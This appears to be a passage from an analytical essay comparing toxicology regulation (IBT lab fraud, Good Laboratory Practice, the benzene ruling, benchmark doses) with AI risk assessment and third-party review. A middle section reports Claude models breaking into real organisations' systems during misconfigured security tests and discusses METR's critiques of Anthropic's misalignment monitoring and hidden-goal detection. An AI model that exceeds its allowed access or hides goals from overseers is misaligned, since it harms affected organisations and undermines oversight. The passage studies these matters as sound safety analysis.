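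Wright moved from Monsanto to IBT in 1970 and returned to Monsanto in 1972 as toxicology manager. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic". Monsanto asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra agreed. A laboratory that wanted to keep its customer could make that change without falsifying data.

In 1977 IBT's president told Monsanto officials that the problems in its long-term rat studies probably amounted to fraud, according to a Monsanto memo. Monsanto promoted Wright the same year. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted Wright and two IBT colleagues, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank, of fraud and sentenced them to prison.

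### Products left without valid tests

In 1978 the EPA met Canadian officials and pesticide companies to discuss what to do about products that relied on IBT's data. According to Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), the transcript shows that the agency accepted that over 80% of IBT's test results were invalid. If the same share of all IBT's work had been invalid, about 30% of toxicology tests in the country would have been worthless. The true figure may be lower, because the EPA was concerned with pesticides, and IBT may have done better on shorter, simpler tests.

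Fred Arnold, an EPA official, told the meeting that replacing all the IBT data was in nobody's interest, because the laboratory had performed many studies satisfactorily. Common Dreams points out that other speakers contradicted him, and one said that few IBT studies were free of discrepancies, errors and omissions.

Some companies replaced their data. Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005) says an EPA audit found that some studies of its weedkiller Roundup were invalid, and the company repeated them all. But most IBT studies were never meant to be redone, according to a campaigner quoted in EcoWatch's *Poison Papers Reveal EPA Collusion With Chemical Industry*.

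Once a pesticide was on sale, the default favoured the company, even when the approval rested on invalid data. The company could generally go on selling while it or the EPA decided what to do about the missing evidence, whereas an applicant without valid tests could not have got a new pesticide approved.

### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA surveyed other laboratories and found that IBT was not the only one with such problems, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, an account by the quality-assurance association RQA. The agency responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. They govern how laboratories plan, run and record safety studies on animals and other studies without human subjects.

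Before a study starts, the laboratory must write a plan that sets out the study's purpose, the animals, the doses and what staff will measure. The laboratory may change the plan, but it must record the reason, and the study director must sign and date the change. The study director is a single scientist with overall responsibility for the study, including the final report.

Staff must record raw data promptly, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and explain the change. The laboratory must archive the data, samples and report. If IBT had followed these rules, an inspector who doubted the rats' weights could have checked the archive and found that nobody had recorded any for those weeks.

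Each laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit, whose members must not take part in the studies they check. They inspect each study while it is under way, compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections. They are usually employees of the laboratory, so they are independent of the study team but not of the company. FDA inspectors don't routinely ask to see the unit's findings, so that the unit can be frank with management. They do inspect the laboratory and its records, and the FDA can disqualify a laboratory that breaks the rules badly enough.

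In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own GLP principles and a system for the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's methods and under GLP, the other members must accept the data. A company can therefore run one two-year rat study instead of repeating it for each country, which saves money and animals. Each government still decides whether the results justify a restriction. But it has to trust other countries' inspectors, so lax inspections in one country can let bad data into all the others.

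### Fraud under the new rules

Inspections are much better at catching a laboratory that cheats constantly than one that cheats occasionally. If 80% of a laboratory's studies are invalid, an inspector who picks ten at random is almost certain to pick at least one of them. If only 5% are invalid, the chance is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and the inspector still has to recognise the problem.

Fraud continued. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, in Texas, for allegedly falsifying data that companies had used to win approval for pesticides. In 2019 animal welfare campaigners released undercover footage from LPT, a Hamburg laboratory that worked under GLP, and former employees alleged that the laboratory had manipulated results.

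In February 2024 the FDA warned makers of medical devices about a rise in unreliable data from outside laboratories, including results copied from tests of other devices. In 2025 it told two Chinese testing firms that it would reject their data until they had dealt with its concerns. A device maker may have no way to tell that a result was copied because, unlike the FDA, it cannot compare its files with its competitors'.

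These cases show that a GLP certificate is a poor substitute for looking at the data. We can't conclude from them that GLP failed, because nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without it.

### A well-recorded study can still be a bad one

A bigger dispute is about how regulators choose among honest studies. In 2008 and 2009 scientists disagreed sharply about whether low doses of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans, were harmful. EFSA and FDA guidelines restricted regulators to a few GLP studies and left out nearly 1,000 others, according to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*.

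In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues objected to using GLP to select evidence in this way. When a group led by Becker defended GLP, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues replied in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009) that agencies were wrongly treating it as proof of good science. They accepted its original purpose, which was to make fraud less likely by setting standards for record-keeping in contract laboratories.

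Rochelle Tyl had directed some of the studies they criticised. Her paper *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009) defends the separate role of studies that follow official test guidelines. It also describes how regulators develop those guidelines and how scientists validate new measurements before adding them. This is a reasonable defence of the guidelines, because a regulator that accepts any published method will get results that are hard to compare. It is a weaker defence of GLP, since a laboratory can keep perfect records while using an unvalidated method.

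vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, answered that Tyl's data on the prostates of mice were flawed although the study had followed GLP. They added that the chemical industry had funded all of Tyl's BPA research, and that no industry-funded study had found effects at low doses, while more than 200 government-funded ones had. That pattern is what one would expect if funding biased the results. But academic researchers also find it easier to publish an effect than the lack of one, so counting papers cannot settle the matter.

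A *positive control* is a group of animals given a substance already known to cause the effect in question. If those animals show no effect, the experiment could not have detected it, and a clean result for the test chemical means very little. GLP doesn't require a positive control, so a laboratory could use an insensitive strain of mouse, dissect every animal in the same careless way, record everything and still pass its inspection.

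In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA by a factor of 20,000, after a review that included academic studies. Germany's BfR disagreed with EFSA's methods. The cut somewhat supports the view that EFSA had left out important evidence, but the argument over which studies to trust continues.

### Which GLP rules AI testing already follows

AI developers have adopted parts of GLP, mostly without using the name. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities before testing, which resembles part of a study plan, though they sometimes change the thresholds. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists updates to the company's thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Listing such changes is good practice, and GLP would require a laboratory to do it. But a GLP plan also fixes the methods, which for AI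 would include how many attempts a model gets, which tools it has and when testers may stop.

The value of complete records became clear in 2026, after Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

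Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. It could do this only because it had kept the records. GLP also requires a master schedule of every study in the laboratory. With an accurate list of which tests could reach the internet, Anthropic might have found the missing set sooner.

### An outsider reads the evidence

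METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, a role somewhat like that of a quality assurance unit. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey that was part of the evidence that its models could not automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on other evidence and said the report did not establish that conclusion.

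*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, dealt with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards.

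Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This resembles the criticism of the BPA studies, and the remedy could be similar. Developers could train some models to hide a dangerous goal or ability, then see whether testers can identify those models without being told which they are.

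The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, like someone who checks a laboratory's final report without opening its archive. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that made METR think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In October it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors had, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. A month later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning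 threshold.

More access did not mean the public saw more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties could not audit a company. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it.

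The first objection seems too strong if GLP is the standard, because a quality assurance unit usually consists of the laboratory's own employees and can still catch mistakes. METR has also published criticisms that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. The point about authority is harder to answer. Government inspectors whom the laboratory did not choose back up the quality assurance unit, and a regulator can refuse the laboratory's data. METR can neither demand to see a record nor stop a release. A government agency with those powers could also read the redacted evidence under a duty of secrecy, as the FDA does with drug companies' trade secrets.

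## The benzene decision and significant risk, from 1980

In the 1970s OSHA, which sets limits on chemicals in workplace air, assumed that any dose of a carcinogen was dangerous unless someone proved otherwise. This moved much of the burden of persuasion to industry, although Congress had not said it should. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court put the burden back on OSHA.

### From 10 parts per million to 1

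Benzene is a liquid in petrol and many solvents, and its vapour can damage the blood. In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing voluntary limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over a working day. Government researchers thought this was low enough to prevent blood diseases other than cancer. They then studied workers exposed to benzene in the 1940s at two Ohio factories and found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia.

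Nobody knew how much benzene those workers had breathed. The researchers first reported levels of 0 to 15 ppm, but later evidence showed that some had been much higher. A Dow Chemical study of 594 workers did cover low exposures. It found three leukaemia deaths, where 0.2 would be normal, and none of the three seemed to have breathed more than 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths about 1 time in 870. But Dow's researchers did not consider this proof that benzene was the cause, because all three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens, and none of the workers exposed to much more benzene had died of leukaemia.

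OSHA's policy on carcinogens let it avoid deciding how exposure to 10 ppm of benzene affected people. Unless there was clear proof of a safe level, OSHA set the limit for a carcinogen at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet. It asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

The final rule of February 1978 set the limit at 1 ppm. OSHA expected it to require about $266 million for equipment, up to $205 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. It would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. The rule exempted petrol stations, which had more than 795,000 employees.

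### What the justices decided

Five of the nine justices voted against the rule in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), but they did not agree on why. The law defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. In the main opinion, John Paul Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. He concluded that OSHA had to find that benzene posed a *significant risk* at 10 ppm before it could lower the limit.

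Stevens also said OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". The side that proposes a rule normally has the burden of proof, as the Court later held in the coal miner Andrew Ondecko's case. Congress had moved that burden to manufacturers for pesticides, but not in OSHA's statute.

Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Lewis Powell, who joined most of the rest, thought OSHA had tried to meet its burden and narrowly failed. He would also have required a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. William Rehnquist thought part of the law was unconstitutional because Congress had left OSHA to choose between lives and money. The requirement to find a significant risk has nevertheless lasted, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), an advocacy group, was still discussing its effects.

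Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well call the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

The gap between the two examples is smaller than it looks, because one gives the risk from a single drink and the other the risk from repeated exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. If each carries a one-in-a-billion risk, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000. That is far above the one-in-a-million risk that the FDA and EPA had wanted to treat as negligible under the Delaney Clause.

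OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them, and it could decide as a matter of policy how large a risk was significant. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, and tighten the limit if the results showed it was too high.

The "more likely than not" test required OSHA to show that the risk was probably significant, not that a worker would probably get leukaemia. If OSHA counted 1 death per 1,000 workers as significant, it had to show that the true risk was probably at least that high.

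### Deaths per 1,000 workers

Could OSHA have met this test? The Ohio study found seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 workers over 25 years, or 11.7 per 1,000. Suppose that the risk is proportional to total exposure, meaning the concentration multiplied by the number of years. If the Ohio workers breathed an average of $C$ ppm for $T$ years, then the number of excess deaths per 1,000 workers who breathe 10 ppm for a 45-year career is

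$$11.7\times\frac{10\times 45}{C\times T}.$$

A witness for the industry assumed that $C$ was about 100 and seemed to assume that the workers had been exposed for their whole careers. With $T=45$, the formula gives 1.2 deaths per 1,000. If the workers had been exposed for only five years, it gives 10.5, and if they had also breathed only 10 ppm, it gives 105. At a limit of 1 ppm, each figure would be a tenth as large.

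Even the lowest of these figures is slightly above one in a thousand. All of them would be too high if small doses are harmless. They would be too low if the study missed deaths, which is plausible because the researchers could not trace a quarter of the workers. The industry witness predicted at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or about 0.5 per 1,000 over 45 years. But that prediction was for workers' actual exposures, which were often well below 10 ppm.

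OSHA had enough evidence to argue credibly that 10 ppm posed a significant risk. Instead of making that argument, it said that the benefits were impossible to quantify precisely and that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit anyway.

### Marshall's dissent

Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought such calculations were nearly worthless. The industry witness had called the estimate "slightly better than a guess". Leukaemia could take more than 20 years to appear, few employers had measured benzene, and exposures near 10 ppm had become common only recently, so there would be no direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm for many years. Marshall warned that OSHA would have to do nothing or mislead the public with arbitrary numbers, and that workers would bear the burden of the uncertainty.

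Stevens replied that OSHA had rejected the industry's estimate partly because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable. That is a fair criticism of how OSHA handled benzene, but it does not help with chemicals for which there is no study like the Ohio one. Marshall's warning is strongest for those chemicals.

### Leaded petrol

Four years earlier, a lower court had let the EPA act on evidence that was also incomplete. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm.

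Such proof was hard to get. People also took in lead from food, paint and dust, and almost everyone breathed some, so researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted the judges' deep disagreement.

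The majority held that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a terrible harm can justify regulation. It did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". It also allowed the EPA to consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. If air and food each put 30 micrograms of lead into every 100 grams of a person's blood, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be.

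The dissenters accused the EPA of using evidence selectively. It had rejected a study of seven cities for failing to control for lead in people's diets, then relied on studies with the same flaw. The criticism was serious, but later research has shown that lead harms children at levels well below those that worried doctors in 1976.

The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to. The EPA had found that lead from petrol posed "a significant risk of harm", a kind of finding OSHA never made for benzene. The D.C. Circuit also asked only whether the EPA's decision had a rational basis, while workplace law required substantial evidence.

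### A finding that the agency can withdraw

The *Ethyl* decision lets the EPA act under uncertainty but does not require it to. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which gave it a legal basis for limiting those emissions. It rescinded that finding on 12 February 2026.

A coalition that includes Massachusetts and California challenged the decision in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog opposed to climate regulation, reported that as of August the court had not yet scheduled written arguments on the main issues. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a separate suit in which environmental and health groups say that the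 agency did not follow adequate procedures. The EPA has since moved to repeal more of its greenhouse gas rules. This could help it leave climate regulation entirely if the courts agree, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*.

An agency that must by law find danger before it regulates can therefore stop regulating by withdrawing the finding. Companies do not have to prove that their emissions are safe.

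### More numbers, fewer standards

Agencies had estimated risks in numbers before 1980, notably for radiation and nuclear accidents. The benzene decision gave OSHA a legal reason to do so for every new limit on a toxic chemical. Travis et al. (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions about cancer risks and found that some of the numbers were crude. In almost a third of the estimates for whole populations, agencies had multiplied the risk to the most exposed person by the number of people exposed, which overstates the total because most people are exposed to less.

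In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease, and ruled that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits, a question the Court had left open in the benzene case. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible. A small difference in risk near the threshold of significance can therefore decide whether OSHA may impose a very expensive limit or no new limit at all.

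Medical experts agreed that the dust in cottonseed mills had biological effects like those of the dust in textile mills, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. They unanimously recommended medical checks on workers, partly to collect the evidence needed to measure the risk. In 1985 the government decided that it did not have enough evidence of a significant risk to justify lower dust limits for cottonseed mills.

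OSHA finally reduced the benzene limit to 1 ppm in 1987, after making the finding that the Court required. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above 1 ppm during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. The range is wide because of uncertainty about dose. OSHA could have started on a new finding in 1980, so the Court was not responsible for the whole delay.

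OSHA also tried to move faster by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule. In 1992 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down all of those limits, largely because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. GAO later found that the major standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. GAO blamed several causes, including the evidence that courts demanded, other procedural requirements and changing priorities.

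### Was the benzene decision a good one?

Defenders of the decision can point to how much power OSHA had claimed. Government researchers had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively classed 269 of them as proven. Its policy would have required the lowest feasible exposure to each of the 269, however small the risk. The first-year cost of the 1978 rule was about $82,000 for each of 300 workers in the part of the refining industry that produced benzene. (Marshall called such figures misleading, because most of the spending would also protect future workers.) Powell argued that money spent on a tiny risk is not available for a larger one.

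Critics can object that, under the decision, an untested chemical could stay in use at high levels because there was no evidence against it. The decision placed the burden of persuasion on OSHA, but the law did not require a chemical's makers to produce the studies OSHA would need. The EPA had the same problem with industrial chemicals, and the asbestos ruling of 1991 made it worse.

Requiring OSHA to show that a risk is significant before imposing hundreds of millions of dollars in costs on others seems reasonable. The requirement caused trouble because the law also gave companies little reason to investigate risks. If Congress had required manufacturers to test widely used chemicals, OSHA could have met the same standard much more often, though reviewing 428 substances one at a time would still have been slow.

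### Putting AI risk in numbers

An AI regulator with OSHA's burden of proof would need an estimate of how much harm a model is likely to cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to produce one, and a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies similar methods to cyberattacks.

The companion paper begins with a set of attack scenarios and estimates the harm from each without AI. It then uses AI models' scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how those models would change each part of a scenario, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. It compares people's estimates with those of language models. It then combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each event depends on the others, and draws random samples from it to show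 the range of possible harm.

Extrapolating from a model's test scores to real harm resembles extrapolating from the Ohio factories to a worker breathing 10 ppm of benzene. For cyberattacks, researchers can check the result, because attacks are common and victims often report their losses. With enough such data, a regulator might well persuade a court that a model probably poses a significant risk.

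It would be much harder to do this for an AI-assisted biological attack, because there are no past cases. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s were able to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but they had records of how often those parts failed. The best comparable measurement for AI is the uplift trial by Hong and colleagues, which had too few successes for a precise estimate.

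Suppose a regulator has to rely on experts' guesses. Their middle guess is that one group a year will attempt an attack with AI help, with a 90% range from 0.1 to 10 groups. Their middle guess for each attempt's chance of success is 1 in 1,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Multiplying the middle guesses gives one successful attack per 1,000 years. If the errors in the two guesses are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result runs from one attack in about 26,000 years to one in about 39 years.

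There is a 64% chance that the true rate is at least one attack in 2,000 years, so the regulator wins if the law treats that rate as significant. Very uncertain estimates can therefore still meet a "more likely than not" standard. If the law sets the line at one attack in 500 years, the chance falls to 36% and the regulator loses. The average across all the possible rates is about one attack in 140 years, because the highest rates are so far above the median. A regulator with the EPA's freedom in the *Ethyl* case could act on that average, and probably should for an attack that might kill millions.

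The middle guesses are the weak point because nobody can check them. A developer could attack them as Marshall attacked the industry's estimate for benzene. A court might still accept cautious assumptions with respectable scientific support, as Stevens allowed. But AI experts disagree so much that both sides could probably find such support.

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged that the risk was probably low but had not been ruled out. The outcome would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof, because a regulator that had to show a significant risk could not act on that review, and a developer that had to rule one out would fail too.

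Stevens's suggestion of monitoring below the limit would also be useful for AI. Before showing that any model posed a significant risk, a regulator could require developers to report attempts to misuse their models. Those reports would miss people who run downloaded models on their own computers, but they would give some evidence of how many people try to misuse models, one of the two numbers the experts had to guess.

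## No-observed-adverse-effect levels and the benchmark dose, from 1984

The benzene decision pushed OSHA to estimate how many workers a chemical would kill. For most harms other than cancer, regulators have not tried to make such estimates. They look for a dose at which an animal study found no significant harm, and allow people a small fraction of it. Toxicologists have used this method since 1954, according to *New Confidence* (Potera 2014). Under this method, a poor study tends to justify a higher dose than a good one. In 1984 Kenny Crump, a consultant working for the EPA, proposed a way to fix this flaw.

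### From rats to a permitted dose

Suppose a company wants to put a new preservative in bread. A laboratory feeds it to four groups of rats, at 10, 30, 100 and 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and keeps a control group that gets none. After two years, staff count the rats with each kind of damage and use a statistical test to compare each dose group with the controls. Liver damage is significantly more common at 100 and 300, and kidney damage only at 300. The highest dose without a significant effect is 30 for the liver and 100 for the kidneys. The lower of these, 30, is the study's *no-observed-adverse-effect level*, or NOAEL.

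Regulators then divide the NOAEL by *uncertainty factors*. They usually divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The permitted dose of the preservative is then 0.3 milligrams per kilogram, or 18 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

Regulators apply further factors when the evidence is thin. For the chemical nitroguanidine, the EPA applied an extra factor of 10 because the study was short and another of 3 because of gaps in the data, which raised the total from 100 to 3,000. These numbers have little scientific basis. Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, thought the original factor of 100 had caught on because regulators needed some number and 100 seemed prudent, and that our having ten fingers "undoubtedly played a role".

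Finding the NOAEL takes judgement too. EFSA's *General considerations* (2017) gives an example in which assessors' NOAELs for the same kidney-weight data ranged from 25 to 300 milligrams per kilogram. The level they chose depended on whether they went by statistical significance, the size of the change or the overall trend.

### Why small studies were rewarded

The significance test is where group size matters. Suppose no control animals are affected, and 3 of the 10 animals given the chemical are. If the chemical did nothing, those 3 could have been any of the 20 animals. The chance that all 3 would land in the treated group is

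$$\frac{10}{20}\times\frac{9}{19}\times\frac{8}{18}\approx 10.5\%.$$

This is a one-sided *Fisher's exact test*, and by convention a result counts as significant only if it is below 5%. A fourth affected animal lowers the chance to 4.3%, so a study with 10 animals per group needs at least 4 affected animals to show a significant effect.

Suppose that a dose truly harms one animal in five, and that the harm never occurs in untreated animals. The table shows how often a study would miss this harm.

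| Animals per group | Affected animals needed for significance | Chance of missing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 99% |
| 10 | 4 | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 63% |
| 50 | 5 | 2% |

A company that tests 10 animals per group will probably be able to call this dose a NOAEL. One that tests 50 almost certainly won't and will have to use a lower dose, so it receives a stricter limit even though it spent more on animals and learned more about its product. The uncertainty factors don't correct for this, because regulators divide the NOAEL by 100 in both cases.

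The same thing happens with measurements such as organ weights. Crump imagined a study in which treated rats averaged 18.4 grams of liver fat and untreated rats averaged 15.1. That difference was statistically significant with 100 rats per group but not with 25.

Crump called this "topsy-turvy". Regulators had to set minimum group sizes to stop companies from running tiny studies, and many studies then used exactly the minimum. Small groups are also cheaper, so companies may not have chosen them to hide harm, but the rule gave them no reason to use larger ones.

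The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses in the study, so a study in which every dose has an adverse effect doesn't produce one. Crump described a company whose rats lost weight even at the lowest dose, apparently because the chemical made their food taste bad. Without a NOAEL, the agency had no basis for a limit, so the company ran a second two-year study at lower doses. The new results fell on the same curve as the old ones and could have been predicted by drawing that curve after the first study.

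### Crump's benchmark dose

Crump's proposal was to draw the curve. Instead of asking at which doses an effect is visible, the analyst fits a mathematical function $P(d)$ to the results from all the groups at once, where $P(d)$ is the probability that an animal given dose $d$ is affected. The analyst then picks a small but measurable response, often 10% *extra risk*, and finds the dose that produces it. Extra risk is

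$$\frac{P(d)-P(0)}{1-P(0)},$$

the chance that the chemical affects an animal that would otherwise have been fine. If half of untreated rats develop a lesion anyway, 10% extra risk means that 55% of treated rats develop it.

Finally, to allow for chance, the analyst takes the lower end of the range of doses that the data could reasonably support, normally the one-sided 95% confidence bound. Crump called this lower bound the *benchmark dose*. Most people now use that name for the best estimate and call the bound the BMDL. The BMDL replaces the NOAEL, and regulators divide it by the uncertainty factors as before.

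Suppose that a study of the preservative has only a control group and one group at 100 milligrams per kilogram, that no controls are affected, and that 20% of the treated rats are. A simple curve with no background risk is

$$P(d)=1-e^{-qd},$$

where $q$ measures how potent the chemical is. The curve passes through 20% at a dose of 100 if $e^{-100q}=0.8$. It reaches 10% where $e^{-qd}=0.9$, so the best estimate of the dose is

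$$d=100\times\frac{\ln 0.9}{\ln 0.8}\approx 47.$$

This estimate is the same whether 2 of 10 rats were affected or 10 of 50, but the lower bound depends on the number of rats. Crump's method finds the bound by comparing how well different values of $q$ fit the data. With 10 rats, the true share affected at a dose of 100 could be as high as 44.8%. Replacing 0.8 in the formula with 0.552 gives a lower bound of 18. With 50 rats, the share could be at most 30.3%, and the lower bound is 29.

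Dividing by 100 gives a permitted dose of 0.18 milligrams per kilogram from the small study and 0.29 from the large one. Under the old method, the small study would have given a NOAEL of 100 and a permitted dose of 1, while the large one would have shown a significant effect and given no limit.

The benchmark dose therefore reverses the incentive. A bigger study can still turn out badly for the company if the chemical is more toxic than it hoped, but on average more data raise the permitted dose, because they narrow the range and pull the lower bound up towards the best estimate. Crump pointed out that a company could work out the limit it needed to sell its product and design a study large enough to support it. *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* (2018), a review of the method, illustrates the reversal with groups of 10 and 50 animals too. The benchmark dose puts the burden of persuasion on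 the company, because uncertainty lowers the permitted dose, whereas under the NOAEL uncertainty works in the company's favour.

The benchmark is 10% extra risk because that is about as small an effect as an ordinary animal study can measure, not because a one-in-ten risk is acceptable. Crump fitted four different curves to data on intestinal defects in rats exposed before birth to the dioxin TCDD. At 10% extra risk, the lower bounds on the dose from the four curves were all between 0.32 and 0.36 micrograms per kilogram. At a risk of one in a million, the highest was about 1,800 times the lowest. Because the data gave so little information about doses at very low risks, Crump relied on uncertainty factors to get from the benchmark dose to an acceptable one.

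### The two methods on real studies

*Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), EFSA's guidance at the time, re-examined studies of ten substances and calculated the largest effect that each study could have missed at its NOAEL. For effects that an animal either has or doesn't have, this ranged from about 3% to 30% extra risk. For the fungicide famoxadone, the NOAEL was compatible with cataracts in up to 29% of animals that would not otherwise have had them.

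The permitted dose of famoxadone is far lower, so this doesn't mean that people who eat traces of it get cataracts. But if risk fell in proportion to dose, and people were as sensitive as the animals, a 10% effect at the NOAEL would still mean a risk of 1 in 1,000 at a hundredth of that dose. Many effects probably have a threshold below which the risk is zero, but a regulator can't tell from the NOAEL whether a particular effect has one.

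Hardy and colleagues also analyzed two studies by both methods. The first tested 10 rats or mice at each dose, and some developed gastric impaction. The NOAEL was 450 milligrams per kilogram, but the extra risk at that dose could have been as high as 47%. The BMDL for 10% extra risk was 171, so the old method would have allowed people 2.6 times as much. In the second study, which measured body weight, the NOAEL was 76 and the BMDL for a 5% loss was 170. The old method was needlessly strict here because a NOAEL must be one of the tested doses, and the next dose up was 215.

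In the largest comparison, *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments*, Wignall, Shapiro and colleagues (2014) ran 880 sets of results for 352 chemicals through the same software with the same rules. For 75 chemicals, they could compare the BMDL with a NOAEL that an agency had used. The typical BMDL was 0.89 times the NOAEL, so switching methods would not have made regulation much stricter or looser overall. But the middle 90% of the ratios ran from 0.06 to 23.7, so switching would have cut the limit for some chemicals to about a seventeenth and raised it for others more than twentyfold. Some of that spread may come from problems with the fitted curves as well as the NOAELs, since about 40% of the successful fits carried at least one warning.

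Pesticide testing provides separate evidence that NOAELs are noisy. European law requires companies to test pesticides on dogs as well as rats, in case dogs are more sensitive. In *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process*, Coja, Adriaanse and colleagues (2026) reviewed 461 pesticides for EFSA and found 107 for which dogs appeared to be the more sensitive species and the dog studies determined the acceptable daily intake. In 83 of these, the NOAELs for dogs and the other species differed by a factor of three or less, which they attributed to ordinary experimental variation. Gaps between doses, study length and differences in body size explained another 21, leaving three cases.

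### Disagreements about the curve

EFSA has recommended the benchmark dose since 2005 for substances that damage DNA and cause cancer, and since 2009 for chemicals in food generally. In its 2017 guidance, EFSA said the benchmark dose was always better than the NOAEL and required it for its own assessments. The defaults are 10% extra risk for effects that are present or absent, and a 5% change for measurements such as body weight. EFSA picked these because they are close to the average effect at a NOAEL, which is also why it saw no need for larger uncertainty factors.

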